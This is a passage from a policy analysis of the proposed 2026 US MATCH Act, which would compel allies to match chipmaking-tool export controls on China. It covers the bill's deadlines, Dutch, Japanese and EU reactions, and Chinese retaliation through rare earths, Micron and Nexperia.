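| Officials send Congress the lists | 60 | 90 |
| Officials report on the talks | 90 | 120 |
| Deadline | 150 | 240 |
| Latest deadline with a waiver | 240 | 300 |

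An ally would therefore have 90 days between the lists and the deadline under the first text, or 150 under the substitute. In 2023, Japan's controls took effect 177 days after the January understanding and the Dutch controls 217 days after it, even though both governments had already agreed to act. A 90-day period looks unworkable for a willing ally, let alone a reluctant one, and even 150 days would be tight. The allies could start drafting early from the tools that the bill names, but they would be preparing to comply with a law they are trying to stop.

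If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to its firms. It could claim jurisdiction over their tools or deny them essential American parts, such as the Cymer light sources that ASML uses. The substitute also lets the department withdraw the exemptions that countries such as the Netherlands and Japan received in 2024. Officials would write to the heads of the foreign toolmakers to explain the rules and penalties. Servicing at the covered factories would also need an American licence.

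Officials could extend the deadline only once, and only if the ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards equal or stricter controls. The substitute also bars any waiver that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones, which gives Lam Research or Applied Materials grounds to object to almost any delay.

The Senate text leaves more room for diplomacy. It calls an agreement with positive incentives "the best and most sustainable path to alignment". Before controlling an ally's exports, officials would have to certify that diplomacy had failed and that more delay would materially harm national security. The text doesn't explain what happens if an ally hasn't matched U.S. controls but talks are still going well. An administration could try to use that gap to avoid a fight with the ally.

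An ally that later adopted matching controls could get the American controls lifted. Under the substitute, Washington would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its controls, including through its licensing practice. This would be the first American attempt in these texts to monitor how allies decide on license applications as well as which items they control. The substitute also states that it does not direct officials to impose controls on American firms without matching controls from allies. This would give American toolmakers some protection against again facing restrictions that their competitors in allied countries do not.

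### From April to the defence bill

| Date in 2026 | Stage |
|---|---|
| 2 April | House bill introduced, with 150 days to match |
| 13 April | Senate bill introduced, also with 150 days |
| 22 April | House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the bill, after the sponsor offers the substitute with 240 days |
| June | Sponsor offers the measure as an amendment to the defence bill, still with 240 days |
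| July | Move to put it and two other chip measures into the defence bill |
| 3 December | Chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backs the chip measures |
| 8 December | Defence bill published with a softened MATCH Act |

The American Institute of Physics' legislative tracker, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), lists 19 Republican and nine Democratic cosponsors in the House. The July date is from Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Chairman Tim Scott's support mattered because his committee handles export controls. He had not signalled it before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

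On 8 December IO+ reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the bill too broad and expected it might slip to 2027, which would have given the allies a delay. But that same day a senior House Republican released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a text of more than 4,000 pages that included the measure. Both chambers still had to pass the act and the president had to sign it.

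Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that the softened version would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today. The Reuters report does not list the tools, but they probably include immersion scanners such as the NXT:1980i, since both April texts cover all immersion scanners. Press reports a few days earlier put the deadline back at 150 days, so negotiators may have narrowed the bill's scope while tightening its timetable. If the bill became law on 20 December, a 150-day deadline would fall on 19 May 2027 and a 240-day deadline on 17 August.

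### What the allies have answered

The Dutch government has objected mainly to being compelled. After talks in Washington in June, Sjoerdsma said that export control "works best when countries cooperate out of conviction", and that the issue also concerned the core of the Dutch economy. ASML's revenue from China over the previous three years was €27 billion, according to NL Times. On 18 November, Stanciuc reported that the foreign ministry had said that each country sets its own export rules and that extraterritorial measures "are unacceptable between partners".

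On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far". He also said that the cabinet was preparing in case the bill passed, according to Quell. That day the lower house called on Congress not to pass the bill in its current form (Nieuws.nl, *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen*, 2026). Dutch members of parliament warned Congress in a letter that it risked undermining the technological lead it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

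Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" in Paris on 2 December and said he would raise it at the G20 summit in Miami. Next to him, French president Emmanuel Macron called for European solidarity with any EU country that comes under economic pressure. Both remarks are from *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times that draws on Reuters. Sjoerdsma planned two more days of talks in Washington from 9 December.

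At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands, and several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Germany has a direct interest because it could count as an "allied supplier country" and have to match the controls itself. Two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German, and the substitute requires officials to consider optics and lasers as key components.

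According to Xinhua, the European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, told reporters that European controls were effective and that there was "no leakage". That may be roughly right if he meant illegal exports, but the bill's sponsors mostly complain about legal sales, which his answer doesn't address. He also offered closer coordination "on an equal footing". Washington could test that offer by asking the EU to add machines in the same class as the NXT:1980i to its common list.

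Japan and South Korea don't seem to have protested as prominently. Japan has at least as much to lose by one measure, since Tokyo Electron got 44 percent of its revenue from China in fiscal 2024. But Japan's control list already covers every immersion machine that meets the 45 nm test, so the bill's lithography rules would change less for Nikon than for ASML. Japan also depends on the United States for its defence, which makes a public quarrel riskier. The rules on factories would hurt Tokyo Electron more, because they cover the ordinary tools it can still ship without a licence.

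South Korea's chipmakers stand to gain from limits on their Chinese rivals, and both April texts exempt the Korean firms' existing factories in China. But if Korean toolmakers make any of the key tools, South Korea too would have to adopt controls or see Washington impose them. It would have more to do than Japan because it has no comparable national list of chipmaking tools.

### What the allies could do in return

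The EU has a blocking statute from 1996 that forbids European firms from obeying certain foreign laws, and it could extend the statute to cover the MATCH Act. But when the EU used the statute against renewed American sanctions on Iran in 2018, large European companies left Iran anyway because they feared losing access to the United States. ASML needs American customers, parts and engineers, so it would probably comply with American law too. The statute would then mostly expose ASML to penalties from both the EU and the United States.

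A newer law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023, lets the EU answer economic pressure with tariffs or limits on services, investment and public contracts. Macron's remark in Paris was close to the law's purpose. But before the EU can retaliate, the Commission has about four months to examine a case, and member states have about two more to decide whether it is coercion. The EU would have to start the process before the bill became law to have a decision by a 150-day deadline.

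The Netherlands could in principle do more damage alone. Its chip rules require a licence for every destination outside the EU, so the government could delay machines for factories in Arizona or Texas without passing a new law. Delays would badly hurt American chipmaking, but they would also hurt ASML, and Washington could respond by withholding Cymer's light sources. Neither government has much reason to start such a fight, and no Dutch minister appears to have threatened one.

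A partial match is more likely. Both House texts accept "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect". The Netherlands could tighten its own licensing for immersion machines, present the change as a Dutch decision and ask Washington to certify it. The Dutch government did something similar in September 2024. Japan could do the same for sales to named factories, where it can refuse licences without publishing a list of Chinese firms. The substitute would also require controls on ordinary tools for those factories, so either country would still need some new rules.

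### Would compulsion last?

Strict American export controls can lead allied firms to try to design products without American parts, as happened with satellites. In 1999 the United States put commercial satellites under its strict arms export rules, after American companies had helped China investigate rocket failures. A European manufacturer, Thales Alenia Space, began to sell satellites it described as free of controlled American parts, and China launched some of them. American manufacturers' share of world satellite sales fell from more than 60 percent to around 40 percent, though other causes contributed. Congress loosened the rules in 2012. By then Thales's satellites were in trouble too, because some of their American components turned out to need licences.

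Toolmakers would find it harder to escape US export controls by removing American parts. The MATCH Act sets the threshold for American content at zero, so a toolmaker that cut its American content from 30 percent to 1 percent would still be subject to the controls. To escape them, it would have to replace nearly every chip in the machine with one from a factory that uses no American tools, and hardly any such factories exist.

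However, a legal claim matters less if the United States can't enforce it. Washington can punish ASML because it needs light sources from California and sells to American chipmakers. If ASML bought all its DUV light sources from Gigaphoton in Japan, American law would still cover its scanners, but the Dutch government could defy that law at less risk. For EUV machines, replacing the work that ASML does in California would take far longer. Forcing allies to comply is therefore unlikely to lead to scanners without American technology this decade, but it gives European and Japanese firms a reason to choose a non-American supplier whenever they have to replace one anyway.

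Licensing is a more immediate problem. Washington can read an ally's list of controlled goods, but it learns about applications, refusals and suspicious customers mostly from the ally's own officials. A government that adopted controls only to avoid American ones might do what the law requires but volunteer no information. Without that evidence, Washington would find it hard to carry out its threat to restore American controls.

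Pressure has won concessions that persuasion did not, probably including the Dutch control on the NXT:1980i. It seems to work best when the ally can present the result as its own policy and Washington bears similar costs. A public deadline makes it harder for the ally to claim the policy as its own, and H200 sales to China reduce the costs Washington bears. A better offer would combine the threat with some of the Senate's positive incentives, a realistic timetable and a joint review of licensing decisions. This would give a Dutch minister something to show parliament.

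The House versions of the bill would also expire five years after enactment. If the bill became law this December, an ally that had matched US controls only under duress could reconsider its own controls in December 2031, when the scanners it had kept from China would still be worth buying.

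## Withstanding Chinese retaliation

An ally deciding whether to restrict sales to China has to consider China's response as well as that of the United States. China can withhold materials, close its market to a firm, or act against foreign companies' staff and assets in China. It can also reward a government that refrains from restricting sales.

How exposed an ally is depends on how long it could manage without what China might withhold, and on what China would lose by withholding it. China could hardly shut out ASML, because nobody else could supply enough immersion scanners. It could more easily punish Dutch or German firms outside lithography.

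| | Supplies from China | Sales to China | Assets and staff in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Magnets and basic chips for Europe's carmakers | ASML, about €8.9bn in 2026 | ASML's engineers, Nexperia's Dongguan plant |
| Japan | Yttrium, dysprosium, tungsten | Tokyo Electron, 44% of fiscal 2024 revenue | Factories and staff of many manufacturers |
| South Korea | Magnets, battery graphite | Samsung and SK Hynix memory | Plants at Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian |
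| Taiwan | Few rare earths directly | TSMC, 9% of 2025 revenue | TSMC's Nanjing plant |
| United States | Gallium, germanium, rare earths | Nvidia, the toolmakers | Tesla's Shanghai factory |

### Micron, gallium and germanium

China's internet regulator opened a security review of Micron on 31 March 2023, two months after the Dutch and Japanese understanding with Washington. On 21 May it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products, citing serious security risks that it did not describe. Micron told investors that about half its revenue from customers headquartered in mainland China and Hong Kong, or roughly an eighth of its worldwide revenue, was at risk. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron would stop selling server chips to data centres in China.

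Micron was a convenient target because Samsung, SK Hynix and YMTC sell similar memory. The Financial Times reported in April 2023 that Washington had asked Seoul to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from taking Micron's orders. This was another case of backfilling, but here Beijing had created the gap, and the Korean firms stood to gain from its punishment of an American firm.

On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its list of controlled tools, China announced that it would require export licences for gallium and germanium. Chipmakers use gallium in radio and power chips, and germanium goes into infrared lenses and optical fibre. China produced about 98 percent of the world's raw gallium. Its exports of both metals fell to almost nothing in August, then partly recovered as officials issued licences.

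China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States on 3 December 2024, the day after Washington extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete halt in Chinese exports of gallium and germanium would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, a tiny fraction of its size. Reuters found in 2025 that antimony was still reaching American buyers through Thailand and Mexico despite the ban.

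### The rare earth controls of 2025

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into strong permanent magnets. China mines about 60 percent of the magnet metals and refines more than 90 percent. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced his global tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. These included yttrium and two metals that keep magnets working at high temperatures, dysprosium and terbium.

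China imposed the licence requirement in response to US tariffs, but it covered exports to every country, so it also hurt Japanese and European manufacturers. China's magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Suzuki and Ford both stopped some production.

The controls of 9 October 2025 went much further, adding five more rare earths and claiming authority over certain magnets and materials made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 percent of their value. The threshold under the general American rule is 25 percent. A German magnet maker might therefore have needed Beijing's permission to supply ASML. Beijing also said it would review case by case exports of rare earths for making logic chips at 14 nm or below, memory with 256 layers or more, or the tools for either.

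China suspended the October controls in November 2025. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the pause now runs to 10 January 2027. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) says that the April licences remain in force. Japan's trouble getting dysprosium and yttrium supports this, although the Reuters story's wording could suggest that the April controls are paused too.

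### Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips that often cost a few cents each. Every car contains hundreds of them. The United States added Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, to the Entity List in December 2024. Nexperia made many of its wafers in Europe, but about 70 percent of its shipments came from a packaging plant in Dongguan, China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

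On 29 September 2025 the United States announced the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one. The rule would have covered Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a 1952 law that had never been used before. It let him block or reverse decisions at Nexperia for a year. He said poor governance put European chip production and know-how at risk.

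In early October, at the request of Nexperia's Dutch managers, an Amsterdam court suspended Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as Nexperia's chief executive and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under outside management. Court records showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Zhang would probably have to be replaced for Nexperia to get an exemption from the coming rule. Karremans denied acting on American orders, which could be true, since the warning gave the Dutch a reason to act without an order.

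China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting on 4 October. Carmakers had few spare chips and needed time to approve substitutes. Honda stopped its Celaya plant in Mexico on 28 October and cut production in the United States and Canada. It later estimated the loss at 150 billion yen, or about $1 billion, for the financial year. Volkswagen warned of possible stoppages. Nexperia made the shortage worse in late October by halting wafer shipments to its Dongguan plant, saying the plant's managers would not meet its payment terms.

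After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, China began to exempt chips for civilian use from the ban. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, calling the suspension a gesture of goodwill, but the court's measures stayed in place.

Nexperia never reunited with its Chinese operation. In July 2026 the Chinese and Dutch governments agreed to leave the dispute to the companies (Wang, 2026, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*). A Dongguan court then froze 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and a Dutch equipment maker, ITEC (China Daily, 2026, *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court*). By September the Chinese operation was sourcing its own wafers. Nexperia has sued Wingtech and others for $2 billion over the separate supply chain, but Wingtech rejects the claim (Global Times, 2026, *Wingtech rejects allegations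 in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*).

On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business and its search for investors, or face fines of up to €300 million. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) adds that Nexperia is expanding in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace the lost capacity. Wingtech says the ruling has no legal effect in China.

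### Did it make the Dutch more cautious?

Karremans suspended his order within two months, which is the clearest sign of caution. A minister who considers seizing control of another Chinese-owned firm will remember that car plants in Mexico stopped within four weeks. The new Dutch cabinet, which took office in February 2026, has also tried to repair relations. On 25 November the foreign ministers met in Beijing, and the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Declaration of Common Understanding between the Netherlands and China* (2026) reaffirmed "the importance of the bilateral export control consultations". Chinese experts quoted by Zhang (2026), in *Dutch FM concludes China visit amid efforts to adjust China ties*, see the Dutch government as adjusting its policy after quarrels over chips, though they have reason to present the visit that way.

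None of this shows that the Netherlands has loosened its controls on chipmaking tools. The declaration promises talks but not licences. The EU's common controls on advanced immersion scanners took effect four days before Karremans suspended his order, and the Dutch government kept its own controls on the older class. Karremans said afterwards that he would do the same again. Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act is poor evidence of fear of China, because concern for ASML's revenue and resentment of American compulsion are enough to explain it.

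The Nexperia dispute probably made Dutch ministers slower to intervene in Chinese-owned companies. We don't know whether it also made them slower to restrict ASML's exports. The best evidence would be licensing decisions on scanners before and after October 2025, but the government doesn't publish them.

### Japan in 2026

Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened Japan with severe economic retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools. Toyota feared losing access to critical minerals. China later retaliated over a different issue, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested in November 2025 that Japanese forces could become involved in a war over Taiwan.

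On 6 January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) to Japan's military or for any use that adds to Japan's military capabilities. *China announces new export controls targeting Japan* (2026), a law firm's note, says the ban took effect at once and was intentionally broad. On 24 February China put 40 Japanese organisations on its control and watch lists, according to Jiang and Xiong, two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun. Thomson Reuters' *China adds japanese entities to export control and watch lists* (2026) describes a second round of 40, announced around the end of June. China now bars exports of dual-use goods to half of the organisations in each round.

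Civilian industry suffered too. Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*, a Kyodo report from July, found that China had exported no dysprosium or terbium to Japan since January and had not exported some gallium products from January to April. Germanium and graphite exports were largely unaffected. In May, Chinese authorities also detained two employees of the Fuji Electric group, accusing them of trying to take rare earth products out of the country.

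Japanese figures are slightly less bleak. Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026) cites Japanese data showing that Japan imported 13 tonnes of dysprosium in the first half of 2026, with none from China in four of the six months. That implies some Chinese dysprosium arrived in March or April. The Japanese figures may differ from China's because the two countries classify the material differently, or because it left China earlier.

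Yttrium matters most for chips, because toolmakers use its compounds to protect the inside of etching chambers from plasma. In October the Financial Times reported that Japan's stocks would last only a few months. *FT*, a summary by Naumova (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives a price of $9 a kilogram in China and at least $1,150 outside it.

The restrictions seem "calculated to inflict targeted pain" without provoking Washington, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026). Takaichi has not retracted her remarks. Japan has not visibly loosened its chip controls either, and it extended its processor controls in February. But the case offers little evidence of how Japan would respond if China offered to restore supplies in return for licences on chipmaking tools.

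### Why retaliation divides the allies

In the earlier example of two toolmakers, if Japan valued complete denial at $3 billion a year, it was only about $0.5 billion better off joining an American ban than selling. Chinese retaliation that cost Japan more than $0.5 billion would make selling the better choice, as would a Chinese reward of the same size for selling. Honda alone lost twice that amount over Nexperia's chips.

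Beijing can also target the ally it thinks will give way first, or decide licences customer by customer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese magnet makers had obtained general licences to supply particular customers. A carmaker hoping to be covered by such a licence has a reason to lobby its own government against new chip controls.

Washington has more to bargain with than its allies, so it can settle its own dispute with China before they settle theirs. In the truce of autumn 2025, the United States lowered some tariffs, suspended port fees on Chinese ships and paused the Affiliates Rule for a year in return for China's suspensions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) has since extended that pause to 10 January 2027. Washington did not pause its main controls on AI processors, memory or chipmaking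 tools, so it gave up few of the controls it had asked its allies to match.

The allies gained from the truce in one way, because China suspended its October rare earth controls for all buyers, but the outcome was more awkward for the Netherlands. The Affiliates Rule had made Wingtech's ownership of Nexperia an urgent problem. Washington paused the rule six weeks after announcing it, while the Netherlands was left with the lawsuits. Nexperia's court-appointed managers still cite export controls as a reason not to return the company to Wingtech, and the rule could come back in January.

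There is no public sign that Washington consulted its allies on the terms of its deal with Xi. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in mid-October 2025 that Washington would discuss a joint response to the rare earth controls with them, and the Dutch government was in contact with American officials about Nexperia. But the White House itself announced on 1 November that Nexperia's exports from China would resume as part of the deal.

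Japan's experience in 2026 is stronger evidence of division. China had suspended its ban on gallium for American civilian buyers, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the suspension now lasts until 27 January 2027. Japan went without some gallium products in the same period. EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026) reports that Japanese officials asked Washington in October to help persuade Beijing to ease its yttrium controls. China replied that it was preventing Japan's "remilitarization". Three weeks later Washington and Beijing extended their truce but announced nothing that covered Japan's shortage.

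A truce doesn't fully protect the United States either. In August 2026, China responded to American restrictions on Chinese firms by tightening controls on drone parts and opening a security investigation into imported office printers and copiers (Xinhua's *China Focus*, 2026). Canon, Ricoh and other Japanese firms make many of those machines, so the investigation could hurt Japan as well.

### What would help, and how soon

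| Defence | Cost | When it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles | Low if bought before a crisis | At once, until they run out |
| New suppliers and recycling | Hundreds of millions of dollars and up | Two to fifteen years |
| Compensation among allies | Up to the full loss | Within months |
| EU anti-coercion instrument | Little until used, then lost trade | After about six months, for the EU only |

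A government pays far less to stockpile yttrium before a crisis than during one. Japan imported 204 tonnes in the first half of 2026, 74 percent less than a year earlier, which left it short by about 97 tonnes a month. Covering that gap for two years would take about 2,300 tonnes, which would cost $21 million at $9 a kilogram and $2.7 billion at $1,150. Buying that much at once would have pushed up the lower price, but the stock would still have cost far less.

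A government can't stockpile everything, though. China controls at least 16 minerals, and chips like Nexperia's come in thousands of types. Carmakers are better placed to stockpile the chips they use, and a few extra months' supply would be a cheap way to protect against losses like Honda's.

Developing new suppliers removes the weakness but takes much longer. After China cut off rare earths in 2010, Japan put $250 million into the Australian producer Lynas, which began separating dysprosium only in 2025. Mines also need protection from cheap Chinese competition. In 2025 the US government guaranteed the American producer MP Materials a minimum price for ten years. *US, Japan race to secure chip-grade minerals as China curbs exports* (Pao, 2026) finds that disputes are slowing joint American and Japanese projects. Recycling can be quicker where factories already exist. Mitsubishi Materials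 gets about 70 percent of its tungsten feedstock from recycled material.

Compensation can keep a government in the coalition while it waits. If retaliation cost Japan $1 billion a year in the example above, its allies would have to pay it just under $0.5 billion to make stopping sales worthwhile again. Taiwan offered Lithuania a $200 million investment fund in 2022 after China blocked Lithuanian goods. But a car plant that lacks a ten-cent chip can't run even if its owner is compensated, and firms that expect compensation have less reason to prepare for retaliation.

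The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument might deter a long Chinese campaign, but Nexperia's customers ran short of chips in under a month. Germany, which sells a lot to China, would also have to accept the risk of further retaliation. The cheapest sensible plan is to stockpile the few materials whose loss would stop production fastest, agree on compensation before a crisis, and begin paying for new suppliers now.

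### Beijing's response to the MATCH Act

MOFCOM responded on 25 April 2026, three days after the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill. The ministry said the bill would disrupt chip supply chains and promised to "decisively take necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies. It did not specify the measures or threaten any particular ally. In July the Chinese embassy in Washington said that arbitrary damage to supply chains "serves no one's interest", as Chow reported.

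China has prepared legal means to retaliate. The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China's chip equipment* describes Order No. 834, published on 7 April, which authorises action against companies that harm China's supply chains and involves more than 15 agencies. Beijing made a more explicit threat over the American rule on remote access to chips. In Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), from 17 November, China's commerce ministry says it "will take countermeasures" if Washington persists.

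If Washington compels an ally to comply, the ally might be somewhat safer from Chinese retaliation, since a Dutch minister who publicly fought the bill can tell Beijing that the controls are American. ASML would be less protected, because Chinese law can penalise the company for obeying the controls.

If the defence bill becomes law in December, China could retaliate without a new measure by letting the suspension of its October rare earth controls expire on 10 January. The controls would then apply to Dutch and Japanese buyers as well as American ones, and Beijing could offer licences first to countries whose governments refuse to enforce the act.
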